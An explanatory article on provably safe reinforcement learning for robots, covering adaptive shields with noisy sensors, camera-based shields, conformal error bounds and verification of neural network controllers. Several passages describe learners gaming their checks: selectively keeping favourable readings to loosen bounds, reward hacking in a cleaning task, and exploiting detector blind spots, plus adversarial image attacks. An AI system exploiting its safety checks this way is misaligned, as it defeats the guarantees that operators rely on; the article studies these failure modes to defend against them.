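The improvement greatly shortens the distance the robot must reserve for braking. At 2 m/s, with brakes of 2 m/s² and a worst-case slope effect *F* of 1 m/s², our robot has to reserve 2 m to stop if it has no readings. If *k* is 0.004 and the readings average zero, one reading reduces this to 1.32 m and 25 readings reduce it to 1.08 m. On a floor known to be level, it would need 1 m.

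Feng and colleagues let an inference policy choose the weights and ε. The engineer can program this policy, or the robot can learn it. A poor policy makes the bounds looser than necessary, but it cannot make them less reliable than the chosen ε allows, as long as it follows two rules about the readings.

### No picking of favourable readings

The inference policy may use the location of each reading, but not its value. Otherwise it could keep the readings that justify more freedom and discard the rest. If the robot took 100 readings in one place with the noise above, and the policy discarded the higher half, the remaining 50 would average about 0.08 m/s² too low. The formula adds a margin of only 0.067 m/s², so the bound would be wrong most of the time instead of once in a million times.

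A learner would find this trick just by maximizing reward, because a lower bound allows faster driving. Feng and colleagues compare it to p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many analyses and publishes the one that gives the desired result.

The program also must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle, even if the inference policy has never had access to its value. If errors make a group of readings too low, the shield permits more acceleration and the robot gets farther, whereas if they make the readings too high, the robot has to brake earlier. The robot's later position therefore contains information about the errors. A policy that reused old readings only when the robot had got far would tend to select readings that were too low.

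The robot can still use what it has learned. The program may take a bound from an earlier cycle, add *k* times the distance travelled since, and keep the result if it is tighter than the current bound. The learner may also see the bounds, because the readings that produced them can no longer be reused.

### The safety budget

Each new bound calculated from noisy readings carries a risk ε of being wrong. The program starts with a safety budget equal to the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts, and it subtracts ε for each new bound, even one that is no tighter than the old bound. If the inference policy requests an update whose ε exceeds the remaining budget, the program skips that update.

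Theorem 4.4 of Feng and colleagues states that, with an initial budget of ε, every state the robot reaches is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires the robot to start in a state where the assumptions, the initial bounds and the invariant hold. The environment must also match the specification, both in how the robot moves and in how the sensor errors are distributed.

The guarantee has no time limit. As long as the bounds are true, every permitted action is certain to preserve the invariant, so motion adds no risk. Only updates from noisy readings can introduce a false bound, and their combined risk never exceeds the risk budget. Once this budget is used up, the robot keeps its existing bounds and can continue driving and learning indefinitely.

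When errors are normally distributed, a much lower allowed risk requires only a slightly larger margin. Dividing a total risk of one in a million among ten updates leaves each with one in ten million, which raises the margin for a single reading from 0.48 to 0.52 m/s².

Other assumptions about the noise can require a much wider margin. In one experiment, the errors were spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and the program averaged 20 readings at a time. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses these limits, gives a margin of about 0.35 m/s² at a risk of one in a million. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the standard deviation, gives about 39 m/s² at the same risk. The engineer already knew that the slope effect was at most 3 m/s², so the robot that used Chebyshev's inequality did no better than one with a fixed shield.

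### Four case studies

The researchers tested the method in four simulated case studies. In one, a train repeatedly travels up and down the same hill, with a single budget of 0.001 for all its training. In another, a train meets a new track in every episode and has to stop before a station. In the other two, a robot has to find a bridge in the dark and an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. In the last three studies, each episode had its own budget of one in ten million.

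They compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield. The learner with the fixed shield received the same information about the unknown quantities, but its guard continued to use the worst case. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Setting | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive | Return, fixed | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
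| Train, irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

The return is the total reward per episode after training. Learners with either kind of shield never crashed during or after training. Training lasted 80,000 steps on the fixed hill and 400,000 in the other settings. The aircraft without a shield also averaged 25 crashes in 10,000 test steps after training.

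The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost, although trains without a shield still did better. The adaptive shield added 2 to 15 percent to the training time, in a Python program that was not optimised for speed.

The difference is largest at the river. The robot has the river's location but not the bridge's, so the unknown is in the safety condition rather than the physics. A lamp lets it measure the bridge's position from up to five metres away, but each step with the lamp on slightly reduces its reward. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it can never determine the bridge's position precisely enough to cross. Its return of −5.0 equals that of a robot that stays on its side for all fifty steps with the lamp off.

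The trains also learned when to use the budget. On irregular tracks with an accurate sensor, a programmed policy that updated the bound at every step earned 9.6, while one that waited twenty steps earned 8.5. On regular tracks with a noisy sensor, the policy with frequent updates earned 6.4 and the one with rare updates earned 8.7. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both settings. This was slightly less than the best programmed policy earned on the irregular tracks, although Feng and colleagues describe the learned policy as matching the best programmed one each time.

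### When the assumptions about sensors and terrain fail

The simulator produced exactly the kind of noise that the proofs assume, but a real sensor may not. If the standard deviation is 0.15 m/s² instead of the assumed 0.1, a bound from one reading is wrong about once in 1,300 times instead of once in a million. Even if the standard deviation is right, large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. If a sensor fails once in 10,000 readings and then reports a value far too low, those failures alone would create a hundred times the permitted risk. Checking directly how often errors of this size occur would take millions of readings.

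Averaging makes the robot more vulnerable to an error that all the readings share. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor reads 0.1 m/s² too low, in addition to its random noise. With one reading, the margin of 0.48 is still large enough in all but about one case in 11,000. With 25 readings, the margin for noise is only 0.10, and the bound is wrong about 60 percent of the time where the *k* term adds nothing.

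The aircraft example depends even more directly on independence. If the other aircraft follows the avoidance rules, it will not steer towards ours. The program has two sources of evidence that it is following them, a radio call and the observed flight path, and each wrongly indicates compliance once in 10,000 times. If the two errors are independent, they occur together once in 100 million times, which is within the flight's risk budget. If one cause can produce both errors, the risk may be as high as one in 10,000, a thousand times the budget.

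The limit *k* on changes in slope also has to be right. Suppose our robot has reduced its bound to 0.14 m/s² on a level floor and then reaches a loading ramp that descends at 5 percent. The ramp immediately adds an acceleration of about 0.49 m/s², but the model's *k* allows a change of only 0.004 per metre. A fixed shield would still use the original worst case of 1 m/s², which covers the ramp, but the adaptive shield has replaced it with the lower bound. The adaptive shield has no model monitor to detect the error, although an engineer could add one.

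The theorem also assumes that the robot's position and speed are known exactly. With a perfect speed measurement, the program could calculate the average slope effect over a cycle from the change in speed, without the noisy sensor. On a real robot, the position and speed measurements also contain errors, which the engineer has to include in the model.

Gaussian-process methods estimate an unknown function statistically. Feng and colleagues consider the assumptions behind these methods almost impossible to check by experiment, and prefer explicit limits such as *k*. Some adaptive shields use other mathematics. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) tested one on a real wheeled robot in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, and *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* presents one that infers hidden properties such as mass and friction.

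### How the risk adds up over many episodes

Where each episode has its own budget, the theorem applies to each episode separately. The probability of any failure during training is then at most the budget multiplied by the number of episodes. If all the train's episodes last the maximum of 100 steps, 400,000 training steps contain 4,000 episodes. With a budget of one in ten million per episode, the total risk is at most 0.0004. Shorter episodes raise this limit because there are more of them. The aircraft's episodes last 40 steps, so there are 10,000 of them and the limit is 0.001.

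A fleet of robots accumulates risk much faster. If 1,000 robots each complete 50 episodes a day with the same budget, the bound on their total risk grows by 0.005 per day. After 200 days the bound reaches 1, and the theorem no longer limits the probability of a failure somewhere in the fleet. The expected number of episodes with a failure is then at most one, which may still be acceptable, but the operator has to choose the budget for the whole fleet.

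The absence of crashes in the experiments is weak evidence that the risks are this small. Three training runs with 4,000 train episodes each give 12,000 episodes without a crash, which at 95 percent confidence is compatible with a crash rate as high as one in 4,000 episodes. The one-in-ten-million figure comes from the proof and depends on its assumptions.

Further tests with much larger budgets show that the limit can matter in practice. On regular tracks with a noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training, compared with the roughly 400 in 4,000 episodes that the theorem would have allowed. With a budget of 0.001, the average fell to 0.3, and with 0.00001 or less there were no crashes. On the fixed hill, the train did not crash even with a budget of 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee. A false bound makes a collision possible, but the robot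 crashes only if it reaches a situation where the error matters.

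## Exploring from camera images

The guards described so far need numbers such as the robot's position and its distance from the wall, but a camera provides only pixels. Fulton and Platzer's experiments took these numbers from the simulator. In 2020, Hunt and colleagues instead placed a trained object detector between the camera and the controller monitor. The monitor still limits the robot to actions the proof allows, while the policy learns directly from the images. But the guarantee now also depends on the detector, which nobody has proved correct.

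### From an image to a permitted action

Suppose a camera above the aisle films the robot and everything around it. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The policy, a neural network, receives the image and proposes an action.
2. The detector locates the safety-relevant objects in the same image.
3. The controller monitor tests the proposed action using the detected positions.
4. If the action passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, the program picks one of the permitted actions at random.

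The speed and heading come from separate sensors. Calculating the speed from two images would add a large error. If each position may be wrong by 0.1 m and the images are half a second apart, the speed may be wrong by 0.4 m/s, and taking the images closer together increases the error.

The detector needs only one labelled picture of each safety-relevant object and one picture of the background. A program pastes the objects into the background at random places, rotating and mirroring them, to produce any number of training images with known object positions. The trained detector estimates the probability that each point in an image is the centre of a given kind of object. It reports the points where this probability is a local maximum and at least 0.5.

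The policy takes the whole image as input, so it can learn about objects that matter only for the reward. In one test, the robot has to collect X marks, and the detector never reports where they are.

Hunt and colleagues chose random replacements because, if the shield always substituted the same safe action, the learner could not distinguish its rejected proposal from that action and would have no reason to stop proposing it. Random replacements make the outcome more erratic, which they expect the learner to avoid. This doesn't work close to the wall, where full braking may be the only permitted action. A network that proposes to accelerate there gets full braking every time and loses nothing, so it may never learn to brake by itself. Removing the shield from a network trained in this way would be dangerous, although Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for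 Imperfect-Perception Agents*, suggest that engineers may discard a shield once the learner has found an optimal policy.

### Four assumptions and a theorem about detected positions

The safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
2. The robot starts in a safe state, and permitted actions always lead to states with at least one permitted action.
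3. The model of the physics allows every motion that can really occur.
4. The controller model covers every action the robot takes.

Hunt and colleagues called these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems in the preprint, but in the 2021 conference version they call the one about the detector strong. They point out that there is no method for verifying such a bound, and no compelling evidence that errors of this kind cover all the ways detectors fail.

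Theorem 1 shows that the detected state is safe at every step. The proof applies the induction from justified speculative control to detected positions. But if the detector places an obstacle 20 cm too far away, the detected state can be safe even though the robot has already hit it. The true state is safe only if the guard includes a margin for detection error.

The margin has to be 2ε, because the detector may misplace both the robot and the obstacle. In the worst case it moves each of them by ε, in opposite directions, and the true distance is then 2ε shorter than the detected one:

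`true distance ≥ detected distance − 2ε`

At 2 m/s, our robot needs 2.0 m to coast for one cycle. If ε is 0.1 m and the detected position of each object can be off by ε, the detected gap must be at least 2.2 m. The worked example of Hunt and colleagues is consistent with this, since it assumes errors of at most ε/2 and adds a margin of ε. However, their formal assumption allows an error of ε for each object, and their overview diagram only requires a detected distance greater than ε, which together give half the necessary margin.

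A margin also means that the shield should always allow full braking without testing it. Suppose the true gap is 2.05 m and the detector reports 2.2 m, so the robot coasts. Half a second later the true gap is 1.05 m, and the robot needs 1.0 m to stop. Even if the detector now reports 1.05 m, subtracting the margin leaves 0.85 m. A monitor that tests every action would reject them all, including full braking, and leave the program no action to choose. Full braking is still safe, because the invariant holds for the true gap.

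Another difficulty is that the theorem requires the detected positions to move as the model predicts. Detection errors usually vary from one image to the next, so a wall may seem to shift by a few centimetres, which the model does not allow. Read literally, the theorem covers little more than a detector whose errors never change. The proof for position errors by Mitsch and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem because in their model the true position follows the physics and only the controller relies on the measurement.

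### What the shield does to the reward

According to another theorem in the preprint, a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the original environment will converge to the best safe policy when the shield is added. This doesn't follow, since an algorithm that converges in one environment may not converge in another. Hunt and colleagues make a more careful claim in the conference version, where they treat the shield as part of the environment and prove that every policy in this new environment earns the same expected reward as some safe policy in the original one. The best policy in the shielded environment therefore corresponds to the best safe policy in the original.

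A policy is "safe" here if it uses only actions the monitor accepts. A policy that would never collide but sometimes enters the error margin does not count as safe. A less precise detector therefore lowers the reward the robot can reach.

### The missing model monitor

Unlike justified speculative control, Hunt and colleagues' method has no model monitor. If the robot rolls onto a wet patch and brakes less strongly than the model predicts, the program does not detect the mismatch.

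Putting the model monitor back would not be simple, because noisy positions cause false alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and disturbed actuators. Its monitors infer facts about quantities that the system cannot measure from how other quantities change over time. Such a monitor might also expose some detector failures, because a shelf that vanishes between two images or jumps by a metre contradicts any model in which shelves stand still.

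### Four simulated tests

Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, with the same algorithm behind their shield. In one environment, the robot collects X marks on a grid and must avoid O marks. The others are a cruise control task, a search for a goal among obstacles, and a cleaning task. The figures are medians of at least four training runs:

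| Environment | Unsafe actions in training, unprotected | Unsafe actions in training, protected | Final reward, unprotected | Final reward, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X marks (preprint) | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| X marks (conference version) | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

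Protection barely reduced reward in any of the tasks. In cruise control the protected learner did much better, and Hunt and colleagues note that a safe policy with the highest reward is very easy to learn there. In the goal and cleaning tasks, both learners struggled to do the task at all, so their nearly equal rewards are little evidence of how much reward a competent robot would lose by using the shield.

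The zeros are good evidence that the monitors and the detector work together in these simulations, but much weaker evidence that they would do so with real cameras. The simulated scenes are visually simple, and every object always appears at the same size. In images from a warehouse camera, people wear different clothes and may be half hidden behind boxes, and the light changes.

### When hitting an obstacle creates more reward

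The cleaning task tests for reward hacking, in which a learner earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. The robot earns reward for picking up messes, and the episode ends when it has collected them all and reached a goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes appear in its place, so the robot can earn more reward by hitting obstacles and picking up the new messes.

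An unprotected learner may discover this, but the protected learner can't do it because the controller monitor rejects any action that could lead to a collision, regardless of the reward.

The experiment shows that the shield prevented these collisions, but it is less clear that unsafe actions offered a way to earn more reward. The unprotected learner took 3,819 unsafe actions and still ended with slightly less reward than the protected one, so it had apparently not learned to benefit from them. The shield also blocks only what the safety condition forbids. If the condition mentioned only collisions with obstacles, the shield would not stop the robot from making a mess by tipping over a bin.

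### Objects the detector misses

A limit of ε on position errors doesn't help if the detector misses an object. Hunt and colleagues explain in the preprint that the program checks the guard for each hazard on the detector's list. If a hazard's highest score is 0.49, just below the threshold, the detector leaves it off the list, and the robot may drive as if the hazard were not there. A lower threshold would catch more hazards but also produce more false detections, which the robot would brake for.

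A single missed detection can make a collision unavoidable by allowing an unsafe action. If a detector overlooks a person in one image out of 1,000 and the robot makes two decisions a second, a miss happens about once every eight minutes that someone is in view. Most of these misses do no harm, because the person is far away or the policy happens to brake, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety in any of these cases.

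Unfamiliar objects cause a similar problem. The detector learns a fixed set of object types from one picture each, so a robot trained on shelves and people has no category for a ladder. It may mistake the ladder for a shelf, which would be fairly harmless, or report nothing. For the set to include every safety-relevant object, the engineer must have thought of them all in advance. The earlier proofs for a limited field of view only partly address the separate problem of people outside the camera's view.

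An attacker can also cause errors deliberately, by making small changes to an image that lead a neural network to give a wrong answer. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) notes that systems that use deep learning to work out their position are vulnerable to such attacks, and that noise and bad weather can mislead them too. An attacker can get past the proved guard by giving it a false position, without breaking the guard itself. Hunt and colleagues name tools against such attacks as a next step for their detector.

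Even without an attacker, the learner may learn to exploit the detector's errors. If glare in one corner of the warehouse hides a shelf from the detector, the shield permits more actions there, and training will favour driving fast through that corner if doing so earns more reward. The learner needs no information about the detector for this, just as it needed none to benefit from selectively chosen sensor readings in the adaptive shield.

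### Error bounds from labelled images

Since 2025 several groups have replaced the assumed ε with a bound estimated from data. Many use conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any detector. For our robot, an engineer could take 999 images with known positions, measure the detector's error in each, and use the 950th smallest error as the margin. For a new image taken under the same conditions, the error is within this margin with at least 95 percent probability.

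The guarantee is statistical, and 95 percent is low for a robot that makes two decisions a second, because the margin may fail once every ten seconds on average. Reducing the risk to one in a million per image with the same method requires at least 999,999 labelled images.

Scarbro and colleagues built a shield on this idea for a small simulated robot that stands in for an aeroplane on a taxiway. A neural network takes a camera image and returns a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. Requiring more certainty makes the sets larger, so the shield more often finds no acceptable action and the robot gets stuck. In their tests, the shield generally reduced failures compared with one that used only the network's single best estimate. They left a proof of safety with an imperfect camera to future work.

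The conformal guarantee requires new images to resemble the calibration images, but a learning robot keeps changing its policy and therefore what its camera sees. If it starts driving closer to the shelves, and the detector is worse at close range, the old margin is less reliable than guaranteed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses part of this problem by letting the error bound vary with the state.

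*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates how often the detector gives each answer in each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the robot visits a state, so they stay the same when the policy changes. Each rate has a confidence interval. For example, if the detector never makes a certain mistake in 300 images from one state, the 95 percent interval for the rate of that mistake still extends to 1.2 percent. The shield uses these intervals and the past observations to work out which probabilities the possible states could have. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β in the worst case.

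If an acceptable action keeps the robot in the safe region with probability at least γ, the robot stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least `(βγ)^H`. This bound relies on the intervals containing the true rates, which they do with a chosen level of confidence. The infinite-horizon guarantee no longer holds, because the bound shrinks as *H* grows. Even with γ equal to 1 and β equal to 0.95, it falls to 36 percent after 20 steps and to 0.6 percent after 100.

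When Scarbro and Mangal tuned this shield for the fewest failures, it failed in 25.5 percent of the runs in a 20-step taxiing test and got stuck in 21.5 percent. A simpler shield that treats the estimated rates as exact failed in 35.5 percent and got stuck in 15.5 percent. Even with this improvement, an aeroplane that fails in a quarter of its runs is far from safe. The guarantee also stops holding if the true rates change, for instance because rain makes every image harder to read.

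### A bound low enough for industry

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses two cameras to estimate a person's posture and predict how it will change. Conformal prediction turns the prediction into a sphere around each of the person's joints. A shield then lets the robot move only if it can stop completely without touching any region the person might reach. These regions have 7.6 times less volume than those from the usual worst-case assumption about human speed.

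Thumm and colleagues report at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999 percent confidence. This bound holds for their test distribution, in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound rises to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a person who works beside the robot all day, well above their target limit of 10⁻⁶. They describe their result as necessary but not sufficient for certification.

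The system also includes a monitor for unfamiliar images. When the monitor raises an alarm, the program replaces the new estimate with an earlier prediction of the person's movement. This reduced interruptions by 24 percent in real-world operation. But the method assumes that exactly one person is present the whole time, so it does not cover a second person who walks in.

### Absolute bounds for known shapes

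A camera image can give an absolute bound if the engineer knows exactly what the camera is looking at. Ladner and colleagues work out a camera's position from an object of known shape, such as the markings on a runway. They divide all possible camera positions and angles into small boxes and calculate in advance which pixels the object could light up from each box. When an image arrives, the program discards every box that could not have produced it and narrows down the rest. The true position must lie in the remaining region, provided the camera model is right and noise changes no more than a fixed number of pixels.

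The dL proofs need this kind of bound, and it doesn't weaken with time. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also calculates strict bounds, but they are for a system with a learned substitute in place of the camera, so they apply to a real robot only to the extent that the substitute is accurate.

If the end wall had a marking of known shape, our robot could use a camera to get a guaranteed range for its distance from the wall, and the guard could use the shortest distance in that range. The method would give no bound on the distance to a box left in the aisle. If the box hid an edge of the marking, the bound for the wall would no longer hold either, because the calculation assumes that the marking's edges are visible.

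## Proving that a trained neural network stays safe

A shield keeps a robot safe under any policy, but only while the shield is running. The policy itself may still be unsafe, so switching the shield off after training can be dangerous. A proof about the trained network can show that, in every state the robot can reach, the network picks an action the controller monitor would accept. The robot can then run without the monitor.

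Such a proof covers one fixed network. If further training changes the network, the proof no longer applies, so a robot that keeps learning still needs its shield. The proof also assumes that the physics model is correct, so the model monitor remains useful. Prebet and colleagues see the main benefits in applications that have no obvious fallback action or that have continuous actions. A failed proof is also useful because it can reveal unsafe decisions that simulations have not.

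### One question for every input

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method called VerSAILLE that reduces the safety of the whole system to a question about the network alone. The engineer first proves a control envelope safe in dL and derives its controller monitor with ModelPlex. The remaining question is whether this formula holds for every input, with the network's output as the proposed action:

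`invariant → controller monitor`

If the network's outputs satisfy the envelope's conditions for every input, the safety theorem still holds for unlimited time when the network replaces the envelope's controller. The proof is the same induction as for a shield. To state this theorem in dL, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer describe the network as a hybrid program that produces exactly the same outputs.

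The formula contains no differential equations, because the proof of the envelope already accounts for the robot's motion. It also does not cover states outside the invariant, since the robot never reaches them.

A toy network for the aisle robot shows what the check involves. Full braking is again 2 m/s², the robot decides every half second, and the network computes its acceleration from the gap *d* alone:

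`a = −2 + max(0, d − 1) − max(0, d − 4)`

The network brakes fully within 1 m of the wall and accelerates at 1 m/s² beyond 4 m. In between, its acceleration is `d − 3`, where `d` is the distance to the wall in metres. At speeds up to 2 m/s, every action it outputs passes the monitor. At 3 m/s and 2.3 m from the wall, the invariant still holds because the robot can stop in 2.25 m by braking fully. But the network brakes at only 0.7 m/s². With that action the robot would need 3.17 m to stop, so the monitor rejects it and the proof fails.

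With VerSAILLE, an engineer can restrict the check to the range of values on which the network was trained. The model then excludes every run that leaves this range, so the guarantee no longer holds once the real robot leaves it. For the toy network, restricting the check to speeds up to 2 m/s would give a theorem that is true but of little use, because in a long aisle the robot soon goes faster than that.

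### Curved conditions and linear verifiers

Programs that verify neural networks existed long before VerSAILLE, but most of them cannot do the check it requires. They work on networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each `max` in the toy network is one such unit. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, the output is a linear function of the inputs, as in each of the toy network's three pieces. If the safety condition is linear too, a verifier can check each piece with standard methods for linear inequalities.

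The braking conditions contain *v*², and the guard also squares the speed at the end of the cycle. The border between safe states and those where a collision is unavoidable is therefore a curve on a plot of gap against speed. But established verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou accept only linear conditions.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called NCubeV that makes such verifiers usable for polynomial conditions. It works in three steps:

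1. It encloses each curve between straight line segments.
2. It gives the resulting linear problem to an ordinary verifier, which returns every region of inputs where the network might violate the condition.
3. Within such a region the network is a single linear function. NCubeV substitutes this function into the original polynomial condition, and an exact solver determines whether the region contains a real violation.

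For the toy network, the line `d = v − 1` touches the invariant's curve at 2 m/s and runs below it elsewhere. A verifier that uses this line instead of the curve must also check a robot moving at 3 m/s with a gap of 2.1 m. The network brakes too weakly there, so the verifier reports a violation. This is a false alarm, because the robot needs 2.25 m to stop and is therefore already outside the invariant. The exact solver discards this state but keeps the one with a 2.3 m gap.

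The third step makes the method complete for ReLU networks, so NCubeV reports a violation if and only if one exists. An exact solver would take far too long on the entire network, but in this step its only unknowns are the network's inputs, of which there are two for cruise control.

The logical structure of the conditions is also a difficulty, because ordinary verifiers are built for a simple list of constraints. The guard for braking has several cases, and an aircraft's rules have many more. Multiplying out all the cases for one aircraft network could produce 39 trillion combinations. NCubeV first divides the inputs into parts and collects all the forbidden outputs for each part, which leaves about 19,000 queries.

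### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

In the first test, a car followed another that drove at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking. It also permits zero relative acceleration, or any value between full braking and full acceleration, if the choice passes a guard. Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLU units and found that it chose unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs. Some of these actions led to crashes in simulation.

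They then trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the regions NCubeV had found. After two such rounds, the network was safe everywhere except at distances below 0.08, on a scale that runs to 100. An emergency brake can take over there, so a small part of the shield remains. The final check took 124 seconds. As with the toy network, the theorem has a limited range, and it does not cover a car that falls more than 100 behind its leader.

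Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with four tools that calculate how a network and the physics interact over time. Three reached no result. The fourth took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and only for 0.009 percent of the starting states. But NCubeV started from an already proved theorem about the physics, while the other tools had to analyze the motion themselves, so the comparison mainly shows how much work a good invariant saves.

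The second test used networks that other researchers had developed for aircraft collision avoidance. They advise a pilot to climb, to descend or to refrain from one of these. Each has six layers of 45 units, and the previous advice determines which network is in charge. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for encounters with an aircraft in level flight:

| Previous advice | Result | Unsafe regions | Time |
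|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 h |
| Six kinds of climb or descent | Unsafe | 5,259 to 49,428 each | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network's advice changes to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two positive results do not cover the message that the conflict is over, and both networks gave unsafe advice in some encounters with an aircraft that was climbing or descending. The system also switches from one network to another during a flight as the advice changes, so having two safe networks is not enough to make the whole system safe.

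In the third test, an airship had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew 30,000 steps without a crash, and the researchers expected a proof of safety, or something close to one. NCubeV instead found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator had drawn each gust at random, and the network was vulnerable only to particular sequences of gusts that hardly ever occur by chance.

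### Rounding errors

These proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real computer rounds. Rounding matters most at the edge of the invariant, where only full braking stops the robot in time. If the aisle robot is moving at 2 m/s exactly 1 m from the wall and brakes at 1.99 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it needs 1.005 m to stop and touches the wall.

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found this weakness in the 2024 cruise-control envelope, which relied on braking at exactly full strength. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then shifts it by a limited amount. An envelope is robust if the controller can always pick an action that stays safe after the shift. They made the cruise-control envelope robust and verified the network again with an allowance for errors, which took about nine minutes instead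 of two. Another program then generated code that runs the network with a rounding error provably within the allowance.

When a network chooses between a few fixed actions and two of them score almost equally, a tiny rounding error can change its choice, for example from braking to accelerating. Higher precision cannot eliminate this effect completely, so the proof has to show that near ties occur only where either action is safe.

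### A network that passed its tests

Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to the ABZ conference's 2025 challenge, a highway problem with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. They studied a single lane, where the network has to avoid hitting the car ahead. The network scores three actions (braking, holding speed and accelerating) and takes the highest-scoring one. Unlike the leader in the earlier cruise-control tests, the car ahead may brake at any time.

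The first network, trained in the simulator's ordinary traffic, drove there without crashing. NCubeV then found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

An action counts as unsafe if it could make a collision unavoidable in the worst case. The worst case may not happen, so not every unsafe region leads to a crash. To find out how often the network actually failed, Prebet and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from random starting states in which a crash was still avoidable. In every simulation, the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had the weakest brakes the specification allows. The network's car crashed in 996 of them.

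They repeated the test with two shields. One replaces every rejected action with braking, while the other takes the permitted action with the highest score. The car never crashed with either shield, and both raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. The car kept its speed in 6.3 percent of steps with the second shield and never with the first.

Prebet and colleagues attribute the network's failure to gaps in its training. Cars in the simulator follow a model that researchers developed to explain traffic jams, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power and started it from a narrow range of situations.

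For a second network, they changed all of this. At each step, every other car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop, and at least 80 percent of the training runs began in states that satisfied the invariant. They also made the task easier by assuming that the car's brakes always deliver full power. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking ahead, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions:

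| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, car ahead brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Time for the check | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |

If 1,000 test runs produce no crashes, the crash rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and that bound applies only to starting states drawn the same way as in the test. NCubeV searches all starting states, including those that a random draw almost never produces.

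The table shows that neither network is safe without a shield, but comparing its two columns is not a fair way to measure progress. The regions differ in size, so a smaller number of them may still cover more states. The first check also considered two cars while the second considered up to five, and the second network was tested with better brakes.

### When the model and the simulator disagree

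Several of the difficulties in the highway study were unrelated to learning. The specification and the simulator described different cars, so a proof about one does not apply to the other.

The most serious mismatch was in the meaning of "brake". In the specification, braking slows the car down. In the configuration the organisers used to train their own networks, the command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, a "brake" command lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The proved envelope does not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained new networks that control acceleration directly.

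They then replayed the second network's crashes with the car braking fully from the start. It still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and in 40 with hard braking ahead, although the theorem rules this out. These crashes occurred because the simulator moves each car in small time steps and treats its speed as constant within each step, which overestimates the distance a braking car covers. For example, if a simulator uses the speed at the start of each step, the aisle robot needs 1.1 m to stop from 2 m/s at ten steps per second and 1.01 m at a hundred, instead of the correct 1 m. With finer steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes the network itself had caused remained.

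The mismatch also affected one of the shields, justified speculative control, which lifts its restrictions when the model monitor detects a wrong prediction. The simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the protection off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the model monitor with a weaker test that only checks whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They had to widen the limits even for this test, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

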